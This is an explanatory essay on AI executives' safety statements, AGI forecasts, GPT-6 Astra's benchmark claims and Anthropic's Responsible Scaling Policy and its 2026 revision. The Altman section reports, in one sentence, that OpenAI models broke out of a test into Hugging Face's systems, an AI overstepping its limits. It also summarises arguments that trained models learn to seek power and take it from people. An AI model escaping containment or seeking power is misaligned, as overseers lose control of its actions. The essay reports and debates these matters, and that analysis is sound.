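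After that, xAI raced like the others, releasing its first Grok model in November 2023 and opening a very large computing cluster in Memphis the next year. But in August 2024 Musk supported a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, including xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk has also said he would slow down if he could, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to do so with the words "Dario is right".

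Critics see the pause letter as an attempt to hold OpenAI back while Musk caught up. The timing fits, and the threshold would have suited him, because a company with no model could have spent the six months hiring and buying chips. His defenders can point to his warnings in 2014, when he had nothing to gain from frightening people about AI, and to the California bill. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, attributed the behavior of AI chief executives to competition, saying they are "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they cannot bear to let someone overtake them.

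The early warnings were probably sincere. But Musk's signature on the letter is weak evidence of whether he would ever hold back his own company, since xAI had nothing to pause at the time. xAI later had models more powerful than GPT-4 and went on training bigger ones.

### The distraction argument

Many of the sharpest critics of the letters were researchers who had been warning about AI for years. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had co-written a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and the Future of Life Institute cited it in the pause letter's first footnote. She replied that the harms "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" She meant they came from concentrating power in a few people's hands, and from damage to the information people rely on and to the environment. When the May statement appeared, she wrote that people should worry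 about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the pause letter would benefit the companies it was meant to regulate.

These complaints belong to what people call the distraction argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from harms AI does now. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the editors of *Nature* have made versions of it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put these together into a single chain of reasoning:

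1. Warnings of extinction make AI seem immensely powerful, which increases hype and investment.
2. They give technology executives a dominant place in debates about policy, where the executives argue for regulating themselves.
3. Companies can then steer public discussion toward future systems and away from the ones they sell.
4. Politicians follow and write their proposals for AI that does not yet exist.
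5. Together, these effects leave less attention for misinformation, biased decisions and lost privacy.

Swoboda and his co-authors are philosophers and social scientists. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral about the institute's critics. For each of the first four steps, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

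The first effect certainly exists, since investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings caused it. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but note that tobacco and energy executives were too, usually while playing down risks.

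Their reply to the third step is less convincing. They note that Pichai called historically inaccurate images from Google's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company that apologizes for an embarrassing product may still prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future. Altman's preference in 2023 for regulating only future models fits this pattern. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that talk of extinction can help companies appear to welcome regulation while avoiding it for products that could not plausibly kill everyone. It adds that such talk also helps with publicity, recruitment and investment, whether or not the danger is real.

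The evidence supports Swoboda and colleagues on the fourth step. Whatever companies may have wanted, Newsom and President Joe Biden did not neglect current harms in favor of future ones. In 2024 Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other present problems. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

The last step depends on attention being limited, so that more concern for one danger means less for another. Swoboda and his co-authors cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organizations and Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady while worry about extinction rose. They concede that trade-offs can occur in particular cases. For example, removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

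This evidence counts against the claim that fear of catastrophe has pushed present harms off the agenda. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how much attention those harms would have received without the letters. Interest in AI rose everywhere that year, so steady funding could even mean a shrinking share of the total. The criticism also fits the May statement better than the March letter, whose signatories asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI and for labels on AI-generated content. Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the center's press release for the May statement, but the one-sentence statement names only extinction as a risk from AI.

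### LeCun's accusation

In an October 2023 post on X, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the three executives ammunition. He warned that if the lobbying succeeded, governments would restrict open AI research and a few companies would control the technology.

He also thinks the danger is imaginary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records him calling fears of extinction "complete B.S." and saying researchers should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. His employer, Meta, also had an interest because it was giving its models away, so rules against open release would have hurt it more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sold access to theirs.

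The largest technology companies have mostly played down fear of AI, though one would expect them to spread it if it were good for business. In Lovely's compilation, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang dismiss the danger. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and Pichai said at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. These statements make it hard to believe that Big Tech as a whole invented the fear of extinction.

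They are a weaker answer to LeCun, who had accused the heads of three laboratories, not the whole industry. Altman's remarks of early 2015 are better evidence, because he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity before OpenAI existed. Still, people can believe in a danger and also lobby for rules that favor them. To prove his charge, LeCun would have to show that the three men sought rules that would burden their competitors more than themselves, and their signing a sentence that proposed no rules does not show that.

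### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that demanded much more than its March 2023 letter. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that developers would build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The March letter would have stopped work on the next generation of models for six months. The proposed prohibition had no end date, but it would have allowed companies to keep improving their models short of superintelligence.

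Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, along with people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 signatures at the launch. By August 2026 there were about 134,000.

The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since people can want more regulation without opposing the race.

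Futurism listed Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk among the notable people who had not signed. Hassabis had not signed either. Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign. OpenAI stayed out, though it had signed a vaguer open letter on building AI responsibly in March 2024, a few days after Musk sued it (Davalos, 2024, *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*).

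*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that the usual excuse for not stopping, that competitors would carry on, is no reason to refuse to sign. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had said he wished there were more time. A prohibition would also bind their competitors, so supporting one would not require any of them to stop alone. The essay calls their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief".

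They may have had better reasons for not signing. Russell described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. However, the text calls for a prohibition, and eminent scientists such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether there is any danger. A broad consensus on safety might take decades, and a chief executive who signed would have had to tell investors that the company might never build what it had promised them.

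## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

People who invest in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are paying largely for technology that the companies have not yet built, and the companies' heads have often told investors when to expect it. Most of the dates were only a few years away when given, so some have already passed.

### Altman's changing use of the term

Altman has changed his account of AGI more often than the others. In January 2025 he wrote in *Reflections*, an essay on his blog, that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence (Altman, 2025). At about the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. OpenAI ranked its progress on five levels, and he said some people would call any of the five AGI. Two weeks later, after some fans took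 hints from OpenAI employees to mean that the company had already built AGI, he told the fans to lower their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025).

That June he told a business audience that the definition of AGI mostly "doesn't matter" (AI Magazine, 2025). He said what mattered was that progress would continue at the same rate for at least five more years. In August CNBC asked him whether GPT-5, released days earlier, brought AGI any closer. He replied, "I think it's not a super useful term" (CNBC report, carried by Newsio, 2025).

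Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, connected the retreat to disappointment with GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a breakthrough. That may explain why Altman avoided the question, but not why he disliked the term, since he had made the same complaint in January, when he was at his most confident. Tegmark was harsher, telling Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models, and comparing him to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Goldman also cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If the report is right, OpenAI had a practical reason to keep the term vague while its contract with Microsoft still depended on the term.

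In December 2025 Altman said on a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much (quoted in full in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*). He suggested that everyone agree "we built AGIs" and move on to superintelligence, which he proposed defining as a system that could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even one helped by AI. Only a week earlier he had published an anniversary essay, OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), whose subtitle mentioned "the path toward AGI".

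Altman then told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still need many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived. OpenAI's models had just broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the breach did not prove the singularity had arrived (*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

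Altman may have believed each of these statements when he made it, since the term "AGI" is vague. But someone checking in early 2026 whether OpenAI had built AGI could have found him saying, within about two months, that it had, that it nearly had, and that it had not.

### The disagreement at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis discussed their forecasts at Davos in January 2026. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model as good as a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Amodei said he did not expect the prediction to be "that far off", according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

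His argument was about recursive self-improvement, starting with programming. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Making chips and training models would still take time, so he could imagine the whole process taking a few years, but could hardly imagine it taking longer.

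Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei had said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the transcript, Amodei says "might" and "most, maybe all". Executives do give short dates, but reporters added some of the certainty in the published versions.

Hassabis kept to his forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He agreed that AI could automate much of programming and mathematics, because a computer can quickly check whether the answer is right, whereas in chemistry or physics somebody may have to run an experiment. He also thought it much harder to come up with a good question or theory than to solve a problem someone else has posed. In a later talk, which Kahn also covers, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs.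 He said they could not keep learning after training or learn well from a few examples, and had poor long-term memory.

Their definitions explain part of the gap. Hassabis requires AGI to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can," including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and he includes robotics. But Amodei was also talking about AI that is better than people at everything, so most of the disagreement is about speed. Amodei said it depended on how fast AI could take over coding. His dates are plausible if better code soon produces better research, but Hassabis's are more likely if research has to wait for experiments and new ideas.

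In a separate talk, LeCun rejected the premise. He said that large language models succeed because "language is easy", and that they lack a "world model", an internal picture of the world used to predict the results of an action. He gave household robots as an example of what the industry still could not build. LeCun had left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that develops world models, so he too had a commercial interest in saying that his competitors had chosen the wrong method.

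### Which dates have passed

The following forecasts include the best-known ones with a date, along with LeCun's, which has none.

| Speaker and date | Wording | What would arrive | Had the date passed by December 2026? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 2024 | "in five years time" | AI that does well on any test people can devise | No (2029) | Reuters |
| Musk, April 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | AI smarter than the smartest human | Yes (April 2026) | Reuters |
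| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI, at the level of a Nobel laureate | He gave only an earliest date | AFP |
| Altman, late 2024 | AGI might come in 2025 (a paraphrase) | Not defined | Yes | Goldman |
| Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see" | AI agents that "join the workforce" and change companies' output | Yes | Altman |
| Musk, February 2025 | "around 2029 or 2030" | AI smarter than all humans combined | No | Lovely |
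| Altman, September 2025 | "by 2030" | Models that do things people cannot do | No | Fortune |
| Altman, December 2025 | "In ten more years" | Superintelligence, which he called "almost certain" | No (2035) | OpenAI |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer" | AI better than humans at everything | No (2027 to 2028 or later) | World Economic Forum |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | "five to 10 years" | AI with all human cognitive abilities | No (2031 to 2036) | Kahn |
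| LeCun, January 2026 | "never", if developers only train language models | Human-level intelligence | No date | Kahn |

The forecast Musk made in 2024 is the clearest failure. At Davos in January 2026, three months before its deadline, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, or by the end of the next at the latest. His predicted date had stayed about a year away for almost two years. Altman's date of 2025 is harder to judge. When an interviewer asked what excited him about the coming year, he answered "AGI", which could mean that he expected it to arrive or that he looked forward to working on it.

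Much of the press reported Amodei's "as early as 2026" as a prediction of 2026, although he had written in the same essay that it could take much longer. Hassabis's two figures are not fully consistent. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, but he also gave AGI an even chance of arriving before 2031. The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* reports that less than two years earlier the heads of these companies had roughly agreed on the late 2020s, and that this consensus was gone by early 2026.

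### Amodei's forecast about code

On March 10, 2025, at an event of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Amodei made a forecast that outsiders could partly check. He said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve, though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. The first deadline fell between June 10 and September 10, 2025, and the second in March 2026.

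He did not say whose code he meant. "The code" most naturally means the code that programmers everywhere write, but he could have meant code at Anthropic or at companies that use AI heavily. He also did not say which code to count. Suppose a company's engineers add 1,000 lines to its products in a week, 600 of them written by AI, and AI also writes 9,000 lines of short scripts that people run once and delete. AI has written 60 percent of the code the company keeps from that week but 96 percent of all the code written.

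The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. Google has some of the best coding models and strong reasons to use them, yet in April 2025 Pichai said that well over 30 percent of its new code involved AI suggestions. In February 2026, five months after the deadline, Google put the share at about half. Firms with less access to AI presumably had lower shares.

The narrower version of the forecast nearly came true. In October 2025, about a month late, Amodei said that the 90 percent figure was now true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Anthropic published no count. In June 2026 the company reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged (added to its shared software) in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless Amodei was counting scripts and other code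 that nobody merged. AI had probably not written 90 percent of Anthropic's merged code by September 2025, and the forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026 also looks wrong.

Still, a rise from a few percent to more than 80 in about fifteen months is very large, and a skeptic who had predicted 20 percent would have been further off. Amodei was roughly right about the direction and speed of change at his own company, but wrong to talk as though it would happen everywhere at once. He may be repeating the mistake in his longer-term forecasts, since a new ability can appear in a laboratory years before most businesses reorganize their work around it. At Davos, however, he allowed for such a lag when he explained why jobs would disappear more slowly than AI improved.

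### Are the forecasts marketing?

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that the companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought the companies also used warnings this way, making people depend on them by saying the technology was so dangerous that only they could be trusted with it. Critics later made a similar argument about the calls to slow down, which they thought helped to sell shares.

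On this reading, a near date attracts money and staff, and a vague term protects the speaker from being proved wrong when the date passes. The speaker drops the term when it becomes awkward. Altman's behavior in 2025 fits this quite well. Amodei's incentives fit too, since Anthropic was raising a new funding round when he spoke at Davos. Hassabis, whose laboratory is funded by Google's profits, gave a later date.

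There is better evidence that talk of AGI attracted staff than that it attracted money. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman explained how OpenAI in its first years had recruited top researchers for less than its competitors often paid. "The pitch was just come build AGI", he said. He said it worked because it put off 99 percent of people and left "the really talented, original thinkers". The pitch was risky at the time, because talking about building AGI could damage a researcher's reputation.

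Goldman writes that talk of AGI helped OpenAI raise billions. That is likely, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's success. A market strategist told her that the retreat from the term was "very healthy", because markets reward execution more than promises of "someday superintelligence". If so, companies could also please investors by talking about AGI less.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the economists' model, this means investors expected less growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity less likely. Bond investors evidently did not treat each new model as a sign that AGI would soon bring widespread wealth. But the study measured reactions to products, and executives'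 forecasts might affect buyers of AI company shares quite differently.

Defenders of the forecasts have several replies. One is that people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that optimists about current methods are more likely to join companies that invest heavily in them. This would explain the disagreement between industry and universities without assuming that anyone is lying, and Altman's account of his recruiting supports it. But it doesn't show that the optimists are right, and a company that hires people who share its chief executive's expectations will have few employees who would tell him his forecast is too early.

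Insiders see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power the next one will use. This probably helps them predict the next year's models more than it helps them judge whether a breakthrough is missing. Insiders have disagreed about AGI despite this knowledge. Hassabis had the same kind of access as Amodei, but the date he predicted was several years later, and LeCun rejected the whole approach while he was chief AI scientist at Meta.

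The best argument against dismissing every company forecast as advertising is that progress has often been faster than outsiders expected. When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions. However, a fast rise on one test doesn't show that any predicted date for AGI is correct.

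### Independent forecasts

Forecasters who don't sell AI models disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

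Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect AGI much earlier. In July 2026 they forecast that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032 and a "weakly general" one in August 2028. The system forecast for 2032 must pass a harder test, which includes assembling a model car. These dates are close to Hassabis's and somewhat later than Amodei's.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a well-known scenario in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human programmers in 2027. A year later, its forecasters estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, or growing about six- to eightfold a year. Amodei's dates are reasonable if that trend continues and extends from software to other work, but the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters evidently doubt that it will.

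Academic opinion in 2025 was closer to LeCun's. Barfield reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging a method and gave no date, so someone like Hassabis, who expects one or two more breakthroughs, could agree with them and still expect AGI by 2030.

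### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Brockman announced the "AGI era" in September 2026 but was tentative about whether AGI had arrived. He told reporters that people might later date its arrival to about that time, and that "it might be about this model", but he left users to decide (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have built AGI.

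Huang was less careful and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the same post he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's hardware and that 400,000 more Nvidia processors were coming, as The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reported. He gave no definition, although in 2024 he had tied AGI to passing tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called Huang's claim "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus thought that Astra met one or two of the points in his own ten-point definition of AGI, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that Marcus saw real advances in programming but no evidence of the same ability more generally.

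Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 percent. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this score came from a setup in which Astra could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test, which removes that memory so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one may be a better measure of what Astra can do in practice, since a person playing the games also remembers what they have just tried. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation said that neither score was proof of AGI, because the real world is far less orderly than a puzzle game.

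Results on office work are more relevant to the Charter's standard of autonomous, economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on a test of automating whole workflows. These percentages do not directly measure a share of the economy, but a worker who failed at more than half of such workflows would need close supervision. Astra falls further short of Hassabis's definition, which requires every human cognitive ability. Brockman replied to Huang that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

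## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic has a standard explanation for building a technology that its chief executive thinks could go catastrophically wrong. In September 2023 it also promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### The case for safety-minded developers at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within a decade, and that "we aren't confident it will go well". The company argued that if powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, it is better to have developers who worry about safety at the frontier than to leave it to people who worry less. It said that a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show competitors that precautions are practical, and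 tell governments what it has found.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, Amodei described the dangers of powerful AI at length and called its arrival a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in one country around 2027. The country might have hostile aims, or terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful one could put much of the world out of work. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. To begin with, Amodei wanted companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

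The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is right only in the sense that no single company can prevent it. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google, xAI and others would carry on, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still reasons from "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". But companies and governments acting together might delay it by years, and Amodei has since called for slowing down. In the January essay, he called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". The belief that powerful AI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling if everyone who holds it starts a laboratory.

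There is some evidence that being at the frontier gives a company influence. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such policies. But Anthropic was judging its own influence, and it conceded that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

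It is less clear that Anthropic has to be in front. According to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after it signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, discusses the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He notes in a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei has accepted that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei's own evidence supports this. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This requires a company to attract good researchers, but not to have the best model.

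The weakest part of the case is the assumption that one more competitor does not speed up the race. OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT to beat Anthropic's chatbot, so Anthropic may have accelerated the industry before it had a product on sale. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that its founders, funders and employees would face, or how its actions would affect other labs.

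The case for Anthropic is much stronger if careful engineering removes most of the danger than if it removes a little, as a rough calculation shows. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that only the first company to build powerful AI matters, and that a careless company would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one a 10 percent chance. If a careful company joins a field of careless ones and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. If its arrival also hurries everyone, so that each company's risk rises by a third, the overall risk returns to 20 percent. If the careful company's risk is instead 18 percent, a rise of only about a twentieth in each company's risk cancels the benefit.

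### Does Amodei understate the danger?

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that careful engineering will remove most of the risk. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic was facing growing criticism from a safety community it had once counted as its closest ally.

In his January essay, Amodei answered the most pessimistic of them, the best known of whom is Yudkowsky. As Amodei describes their argument, developers train a model to pursue many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of these goals, so the model learns to seek power in general, and once it is capable enough, it takes power from people. Amodei replied that this assumes a model with a single, coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much messier than that.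 Models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these characters.

He accepted a milder version of the worry, that developers cannot predict all of a model's behavior and that some of its strange behavior will be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game. He therefore called misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but denied that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable.

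This is a good reply to someone who claims to be certain of disaster, but a weaker one to someone who puts the chance at one in ten, the bottom of Amodei's own range in 2023. He gave no number this time. He wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, but he also described training as "more an art than a science", which is not an obvious basis for confidence. He suggested that people who don't build AI every day misjudge how easily neat arguments about it go wrong. But Hinton and Bengio, who did much to invent the methods, had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence three months earlier.

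Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution will be enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That may explain Amodei's belief, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic does more harm by drawing competitors toward superintelligence than good by getting them to adopt its standards.

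### How the promise worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous, such as being able to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It matched these thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 meant stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like.

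Staff had to test new models regularly to see how close they were to a threshold. If a model was going to cross one before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures. The word "implicitly" understates the requirement. A year later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research group, also treats the pause as a commitment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

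The condition nearly applied in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that someone might be able to use the new Claude Opus 4 to make something like COVID. Anthropic could not rule this out, so it released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards switched on, including classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic did not have to pause because the safeguards were ready in time. It later judged that they had come at a reasonable cost and credited the policy with making staff build them faster.

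Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise by then. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. But the changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the decision to drop this commitment to March 2025, less than two months before the release. On May 14, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

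On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, the one for models that can do AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that a developer whose models could automate AI research be able to argue strongly that even a powerful state could not steal the models and cause a catastrophe with them. But Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

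Anthropic itself promises mainly to publish. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months and keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments". These goals can still lead to real work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons. However, Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress on them.

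Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

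Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic has promised no delay in this case, because it has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This case worries people most, and OpenAI's Charter has a similar gap, because OpenAI promised to stop only if a rival was clearly ahead.

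The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. Since July 2026, the term has applied only if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looked likely to accelerate further. Until one of these conditions is met, Anthropic would not be obliged to wait even if it had a large lead.

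Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a lead, but it has not ruled out doing so. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause, and in the July version it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not apply. In November 2026 it delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delay a proactive step.

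### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops and the others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

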